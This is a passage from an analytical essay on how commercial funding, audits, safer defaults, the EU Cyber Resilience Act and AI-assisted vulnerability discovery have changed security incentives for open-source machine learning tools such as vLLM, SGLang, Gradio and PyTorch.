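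The developers of MCP knew it lacked access control, since they mentioned the omission. They chose to release first and add it later, much as economic theory predicts for a new platform that needs other people to build on it. Many early MCP connections were between two programs on the same computer, where the operating system already limits access, so the omission was less serious there than it would be between companies. It became more dangerous as people put MCP servers on the internet. The case therefore supports both the speed explanation and the explanation that code becomes unsafe in a new setting. It is not evidence against frequent releases, because frequent revisions added the missing rules within months.

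Leaked passwords and access keys are much weaker evidence of haste, because publishing a key takes only one careless moment, which can happen in a slow project as easily as in a fast one. In November 2025, the security company Wiz reported that 65% of 50 leading AI companies had leaked working secrets on GitHub. Its search included places that ordinary scans miss, such as deleted copies of repositories. The figure is high for companies with the money to prevent such leaks, but a company with more staff and repositories also has more chances to make the mistake.

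To show that speed caused the leaks, Wiz would have needed to compare these companies with equally large ones that release less often, or to find that the leaks clustered just before launches. The leaks do show that the companies lacked effective automatic checks. A scanner can check code for keys in a few seconds before a developer publishes it, so even a company in a hurry has time to run one.

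A regular release schedule does not remove every deadline, however. When an AI company releases a new model, developers of inference servers compete to support it from the first day. vLLM's developers announce "Day-0" support on their blog for models including Kimi K3 and Inkling, and SGLang's developers advertised the same for a DeepSeek model in version 0.5.3. vLLM's developers added the code for Kimi K3, two interfaces for it and several speed improvements in a single release, version 0.27.0. Contributors working on day-0 support cannot wait two weeks for the next version, as they could with an ordinary feature.

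If these deadlines cause insecure code, flaws should be more common in code for new models than in code that developers added without a launch date. SGLang's image module, which repeated a known pickle flaw, was new code of roughly the first kind, but one case can't show how common such flaws are. Anyone could test the idea with public records by tracing each vulnerability in vLLM and SGLang back to the change that introduced it and checking whether that change was part of a launch.

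### When users outnumber maintainers

Growth in users can cause security problems even if the code does not change. Nguyen and colleagues describe a discussion about ComfyUI, a program for generating images. By default it accepted connections only from the user's own computer. Many users added a setting that made it accept connections from anywhere, apparently without understanding what this did, and exposed more than 1,000 copies to the internet. Because the default was safe, neither haste nor a missing review explains the exposure. Such a mistake is almost certain when a program has a very large audience, even if it might never happen among a hundred expert users.

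SGLang has many users for each person responsible for it. In early 2026, ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source packages, counted 15.7 million downloads in a month and six maintainers. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so SGLang has far fewer users than downloads. The six are also probably only the people who can publish the package, and others may review code. Still, if those six handle vulnerability reports on top of their other work, it is less surprising that CERT/CC's messages went unanswered.

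vLLM has many more contributors than it used to, from 166 for version 0.8.0 to 277 for version 0.29.0, but this does not mean that it has enough reviewers. Of the 277, 91 were contributing for the first time, and somebody with more experience had to check their work. If each of June's 64 daily changes needed half an hour of careful reading, the reading alone would take 32 hours a day, or four people doing nothing else. Automatic tools can take over part of this. A program at vLLM looks for the cause of new test failures every night, and Luu reports that it correctly identifies the failure and the responsible commit about 70% of the time. But it starts from a failed test, and an open port or an unsafe pickle usually passes every test.

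Releasing less often would not reduce the work of reviewing changes. If vLLM's developers went back to releasing every two months, they would still have 64 changes a day to read, and each release would contain about four times as many changes as it does now. To reduce each reviewer's load, they would have to accept fewer changes or find more reviewers. Accepting fewer changes would hurt a project that competes on the number of models it supports, and the number of reviewers depends largely on whether companies that use the software will pay people to review changes.

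## Which incentives changed as AI became commercial

Companies now pay people to do work on inference servers that students once did on the side. If academic rewards were the main reason for weak security, this funding should have improved it. Comparing security before and after the change can test that only roughly, because AI software also became a more attractive target over the same years. Some of the improvements came soon after an attack or an embarrassing disclosure, so publicity may explain them just as well as commercial incentives do.

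### Who pays, and for what

Investors valued Inferact, a company founded by vLLM's developers, at $800 million when it launched in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026) reports that the company promised to improve the free software's performance and support new kinds of models and more types of hardware. A job posting listed monitoring, troubleshooting and disaster recovery as features of Inferact's own product. None of this is specifically security work, although Inferact may do some without announcing it.

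SGLang has a similar company behind it. RadixArk, whose team includes people who helped develop SGLang, raised $100 million at a $400 million valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD back $100M round for AI tooling startup RadixArk* (2026). The news came out on 5 May 2026, and ten weeks later SGLang's maintainers had still not replied to CERT/CC about the flaw in their backup system. Ten weeks is a short time to hire people, and CERT/CC may have written before the money arrived, but a lack of money is no longer a convincing reason for the maintainers' silence.

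vLLM has done better, partly because Red Hat sells products that contain it. Two of the four people on vLLM's vulnerability team, Russell Bryant and Huzaifa Sidhpurwala, work for Red Hat. Under vLLM's rules, the team assesses each report, helps the maintainers to fix the flaw and writes the public notice. Red Hat has an obvious reason to pay for this, since it has to tell its own customers whether a flaw affects them. It did so in Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025), a bulletin about a flaw in one way of sharing a model's intermediate results between machines. Red Hat's products do not turn on multi-machine set-ups by default.

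Even so, vLLM was short of people to fix problems. In 2025 the founder of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranges security audits, offered the project a free one in a public exchange, *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM* (posted under the name Derek_OSTIF). A maintainer welcomed the offer but replied that "the #1 thing we need" was people to help with fixes. The founder then offered help with the backlog too.

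Foundations have also taken on more projects. In 2025 the PyTorch Foundation (2026) added 16 members and took on vLLM, Ray and DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. In October 2026 it announced nine more members, including the cloud companies Nebius and Nscale and the online retail company Shopify. Hosting protects a project from the loss of a single sponsor but does not necessarily provide extra staff. When Safetensors joined in April 2026, its trademark and repository moved to the foundation, but the same two Hugging Face maintainers continued to run it day to day.

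The clearest new money for security came in March 2026, when the Linux Foundation (2026) announced a total of $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI to strengthen open-source security. The money is for open-source software in general, of which machine learning tools are only a small part, and it is a twentieth of the $250 million that investors put into Inferact and RadixArk. The comparison is a little unfair, since those companies have to pay for everything they do, but it gives an idea of the priorities.

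### Commissioned audits and bug bounties

Hugging Face paid Trail of Bits to audit Gradio 5, a Python library that gives a machine learning model a web page where people can try it. Trail of Bits' *Hugging Face Gradio* (2024) dates the review to July 2024 and lists 27 issues, eight of them high severity, from four weeks of work. One issue was that Gradio skipped its check on which website a request came from whenever the request included a cookie. Such requests most need the check because cookies often identify a logged-in user. A less serious flaw was that setting the monitoring option to "False" did not turn monitoring off.

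After Trail of Bits audited Gradio, Hugging Face changed the framework's defaults so that programs would be safer on a user's own computer, on a company's server or behind a shared link, according to the firm's *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (2024). Trail of Bits had spent about the same effort auditing YOLOv7 a year earlier, but the researchers who developed it never replied. This contrast is roughly what the incentive explanation predicts. However, a client that pays for an audit has already decided to act on it, so the contrast exaggerates the effect of commercial ownership.

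Bad publicity may have prompted the audit. On 31 May 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that attackers might have obtained secrets from Spaces, its service for hosting small applications. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting File Read Vulnerabilities in Gradio to Steal Secrets from Hugging Face* (2024) describes two serious Gradio flaws. Its writers had reported them in December 2023 and demonstrated that the flaws could expose such secrets. Hugging Face fixed Gradio promptly, but the flaws remained exploitable in some applications on Spaces until shortly before the article appeared. The company may have planned its audit before the breach. Publicity is also hard to separate from commerce, because a breach hurts a company largely through the customers it might lose.

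The audit missed at least one flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-63* (2026) describes a flaw that was in Gradio from version 4.16.0 until version 6.6.0, including all of version 5. If an application outside Spaces had a Hugging Face login button, anyone could make the server fetch its own access token by visiting the login address. OSV published the flaw in February 2026, 19 months after the audit.

A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, costs less than an audit and can continue indefinitely. Records on the bounty site huntr include seven reports about Gradio from April to June 2024. Only one was paid, earning $125 for a medium-severity flaw. Of the others, two were marked as spam, two as not applicable and one as a duplicate, and its sender withdrew the last. Several of the reports' titles read like scanner output. Seven reports are a tiny sample, but somebody had to read the useless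 ones, and $125 would not pay for much of an expert's time.

Donors now pay for audits that no single company has commissioned. In January and February 2026, Trail of Bits examined ExecuTorch, the part of PyTorch that runs models on phones and other small devices. In *PyTorch ExecuTorch Audit Complete!*, Woeste reports 42 findings, eight of them high severity, and thanks Alpha-Omega, the fund behind the earlier audit of 25 AI projects. This time the maintainers worked with the auditors to resolve the findings, and the auditors checked the fixes. The auditors warned that most findings concerned how the software checks its input, and that a complete review was still necessary.

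OSTIF's other published reviews that spring were of general Python packages, such as Requests, which programs use to fetch data from websites. According to Woeste (2026), OSTIF had five more audits under way and planned to work on projects used in AI. Reviews of general packages also help machine learning software, much of which depends on those packages. But only a handful of well-known projects still get audits, and the typical research repository has no company or donor to pay for one.

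### Safer defaults

PyTorch's function for loading saved models, torch.load, used to unpickle any file it received unless users turned on its restricted mode, weights_only. PyTorch's developers warned from version 2.4 that this would change, and made the restricted mode the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. The change came about eight years after PyTorch's public release in 2017, when Python's manual already warned against loading untrusted pickles.

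In the restricted mode, the loader imports only a short list of functions needed to rebuild a model's numbers. The developer mikaylagawarecki, in *BC-Breaking Change*, called the old behaviour "inherently unsafe" and cited a recent attack. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, had hidden malicious code in saved models and disrupted training on a large cluster. Because the attacker was a colleague of the victims, the attack disproved the old assumption that everyone inside a cluster is trustworthy. The warnings had begun before the attack, so it cannot have started the change, but it probably made the inconvenience easier to defend.

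Anyone who had saved a whole network as a Python object, instead of only its numbers, now got an error unless they turned PyTorch's restriction off. One contributor, vviitani-amd, proposed turning it off throughout fairseq, a research toolkit from Meta, so that its code would keep working. A single line like this would restore the old danger in every program that uses the toolkit. Microsoft's onnxruntime, which runs trained models, switched two of its scripts to the restricted mode only in 2026, in *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints*. The switch still mattered for anyone with an older version of PyTorch.

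OSV's *PyTorch* entry on CVE-2025-32434 describes a way to run commands through torch.load in versions before 2.6, even with the restricted mode on. PyTorch's documentation had called that mode safe, so careful users who had turned it on were exposed as well.

Safetensors removes the problem because its files cannot contain instructions. Each file contains a description of the data, limited to 100 megabytes, followed by the model's numbers. Hugging Face, which hosts models that people share, released the format in 2022. In *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the company writes that the risk of pickle was "acceptable" while machine learning was young but would become unacceptable once people routinely shared models. The company thus attributes the need for a safer format to a change in how models were used. Hugging Face would lose users if files on its site ran malicious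 code on their computers, so it has a stake in preventing harm that a model's creator can ignore.

Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face's site, and tens of thousands of models use it. Speed probably contributed to its adoption, along with security. A program can read a Safetensors file straight from disk without making an extra copy in memory, and can load one part of a model without reading the rest. PyTorch's restricted mode, by contrast, mostly gave users error messages. Hugging Face and the PyTorch team are working on building Safetensors into PyTorch, but PyTorch's ordinary way of saving a model still produces a pickle file.

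Both changes apply only to files, so they do not protect an inference server that unpickles messages from the network. This is how SGLang's developers were still adding and repairing such code in 2026.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Until recently, companies shared information about vulnerabilities mainly by choice (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes some of this sharing compulsory for companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. The Act entered into force in December 2024, but its duties start in stages.

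The reporting duty for manufacturers began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The online system for these reports also opened on 11 September, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. At the end of October, companies still could not use it to file automatically or to report other flaws voluntarily. ENISA upgraded the system on 4 November.

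Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then assess their products' security risks, reduce those risks to an acceptable level whatever their commercial strategy, and test the products regularly. They must also handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the guidance on these rules that the European Commission adopted in July.

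The rules for free software depend on who earns money from it.

| Who | Duties under the Act |
|---|---|
| A student who publishes research code for free | None |
| Someone who contributes to a project that others control | None |
| A company that sells an installable product containing free software | All the duties of a manufacturer, including checks on the free components |
| A foundation or company that sustains free software meant for commercial use (a "steward") | A written security policy, cooperation with authorities and, from December 2027, some reporting |
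| A company that only lets users reach its software over the internet | Usually none under this Act |

Regular releases do not make a project commercial, and neither do donations, unless people in effect have to donate to get the software. Under the recitals in the European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024), software that a non-profit develops is also exempt if the organisation spends all its surplus on its non-profit aims. YOLOv7's developers would therefore probably have had no obligations, but a company that built the software into a camera would have had to check it first. Trail of Bits suggested this division of labour.

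The PyTorch Foundation seems to fit the definition of a steward for the projects it hosts. Inferact's position is less clear. It would be the manufacturer of any installable version of vLLM it sold, but the Act usually wouldn't cover a service it ran on its own machines. That gap is unfortunate if Choudhary and Zhang are right that online vendors do best by releasing software earlier and with more defects.

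Fines could change a manufacturer's decision about when to release. In the invented example from the economic models, a delay for security work cost the maker $100,000 and cut the chance of a breach from 10% to 2%. The maker bore only $500,000 of the damage from a breach, so it released at once. If every breach also led to a fine F, the delay would pay when

0.08 × ($500,000 + F) > $100,000,

which means a fine above $750,000. If authorities fined the maker for only one breach in ten, the fine would have to exceed $7.5 million. The Act allows up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so even the second figure is possible, though authorities must take a company's size into account.

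In *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026), ComplexDiscovery interprets the Act to mean that fines start only in December 2027, 15 months after the reporting duty, although no authority has confirmed this. Stewards will face no fines, as the European Commission also states. The reporting duty is narrow. Flaws like the SGLang ones that CERT/CC published need no report unless a manufacturer has reliable evidence that somebody has exploited them.

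Nobody outside the authorities can yet tell whether the Act has changed behaviour, because the reports are not public. ENISA's first report on trends is due by September 2028.

### Do customers ask for security?

There is less evidence about buyers than about the law. Red Hat's bulletins suggest that some customers want to know about flaws, and the PyTorch Foundation advertises "enterprise-grade security", presumably because it thinks some people care about it. But in the interviews by Mink and colleagues, even a defence contractor's clients often did not ask for protection. None of this shows how often buyers reject a fast inference server because it is insecure.

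The Act may indirectly create demand for security. A manufacturer that has to check the free components in its product has a reason to ask whether their maintainers publish a security policy, fix flaws promptly and respond to reports. Projects whose maintainers can show that they do may win users from other projects. The effect will depend largely on whether manufacturers examine the code or only collect documents.

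### Cheaper expertise

AI has made it much cheaper to find vulnerabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to secure their software. Anthropic also used the model to scan thousands of open-source projects. By 22 May, it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 281 projects, according to figures from its website that Openwall (2026) reproduces.

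Most of these reports seem sound. Open Source For You's *IBM Joins Project Glasswing Amid 10,000+ Flaw Discovery* says that six independent security firms reviewed 1,752 of the model's findings and confirmed more than 90% of them. Only 4% of the static analysis warnings that Rani and Rossow checked were plausible risks. The samples are too different for an exact comparison, but a maintainer has much better reason to read a report from this model than a raw list of warnings.

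It is unclear how much machine learning software the project covered. AhnLab's *ProjectGlasswing Disclosure Vulnerability Security Update Advisory (Anthropic)* names 16 affected products from the early disclosures, including web servers, an encryption library and the image program ImageMagick. None is a machine learning framework or inference server. But the list covers only a small fraction of the 281 projects, and Anthropic normally waits for a patch or 90 days before it publishes a flaw.

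Machine learning tools still have flaws to find. In August 2026, researchers presented ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp in connection with DEF CON, a hacking conference. Underhill (2026) reports in *DEF CON 34* that several were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory. Such errors are typical of C and C++, the languages used for llama.cpp and half the products on AhnLab's list, so the same methods should work on llama.cpp as on those products.

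Maintainers have not kept up with the reports. By 22 May they had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws, or 6%. They had patched 75 of 530 that Anthropic rated high or critical, or 14%. These shares are low partly because many of the reports were only weeks old. The average project had received between five and six reports, and a fix took about two weeks, so fixing them one at a time would take a maintainer nearly three months. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

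Reports from less careful users of AI add to maintainers' work. The Linux Foundation cited the flood of automated findings as the reason for its $12.5 million in grants, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer of the Linux kernel, said in the same announcement that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem. He wanted people and tools to help sort the reports. vLLM's maintainer had asked for similar help a year earlier.

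A proof could spare maintainers some of this work by ruling out a type of flaw. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it had to repair bugs first. Such proofs used to be extremely expensive, and the best-known one, for the core of the seL4 operating system, took 20 person-years. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that such proofs could eventually replace the race to patch. Galois sells formal verification, but the work on the 123 libraries supports its claim that the cost has fallen.

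Anthropic's example is a library for RISC-V computer chips. Claude proved that certain test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It is unclear whether any machine learning tools are among the 123. Such proofs would suit llama.cpp well, but they would not have caught ShadowMQ, because a server that unpickles a stranger's message is working as written and makes no memory error. To catch that flaw with a proof, somebody would first have to state the rule that no message may run code, and a developer who thought of that rule could use a safer format instead.

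Attackers benefit from easier access to expertise too. People will probably find the first flaw in a new program sooner, which makes early release riskier for users. AI has also made ignorance a weaker explanation for insecure code. In 2022, a maintainer who did not know what recv_pyobj does would have had to find an expert or read the library's source. In 2026, they can ask a model in seconds, but they still have to think to ask and find time to fix the code.

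### What has stayed the same or become worse

Academic credit has barely changed, and universities still value research above software maintenance. The Cyber Resilience Act adds no pressure because it deliberately exempts non-commercial research code. A student who publishes an inference server today has better tools than Kwon had in 2022 but almost the same reasons to prioritize speed.

Competition over features has probably become stronger. vLLM and SGLang already competed for users, and each now has a company behind it whose investors expect a return. In the economic models, stronger competition increases the profit a maker loses by delaying a release.

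Developers still copy code, and the new money and the new law do little to stop them. A manufacturer must check its product's components but can easily miss a pasted file. AI models could help by searching many projects for copies of a known flaw, but the same few maintainers would then receive more reports.

| Incentive | Around 2022–2023 | December 2026 | Effect on security | Strength of the evidence |
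|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding for developers | Students and small grants | $250 million for two companies, with plans mainly for performance | Unclear | Strong on the sums, weak on the effect |
| Paid security staff | Few or none in academic projects | Red Hat staff on vLLM's vulnerability team; SGLang still slow to respond | Better in some projects | Moderate, from two projects |
| Audits and bounties | Uninvited audits that maintainers could ignore | Companies and donors pay, and maintainers fix the findings | Better for well-known projects | Moderate; publicity may explain part of it |
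| Defaults for loading models | Unrestricted pickle | Restricted loading in PyTorch; Safetensors on Hugging Face | Better for files, little change for network messages | Strong |
| Law | Mostly voluntary disclosure | Manufacturers must report exploited flaws; wider duties start in December 2027 | Probably better for products, no change for research code | Strong on the rules, none yet on the effect |
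| Customer demand | Little sign of it | Some demand through vendors such as Red Hat | Slightly better | Weak |
| Cost of finding flaws | Weeks of expert work | AI finds large numbers quickly | Helps defenders and attackers | Strong in general, weak for machine learning tools |
| Capacity to fix flaws | Few maintainers | More reports than maintainers can handle | Worse | Moderate |
| Academic credit | Rewards papers over maintenance | Much the same | No change | Moderate |
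| Rivalry over features | Projects compete for users | Companies with investors compete for customers | Probably worse | Moderate |
| Copying | Developers copy code without its warnings | Much the same | No change | Weak |
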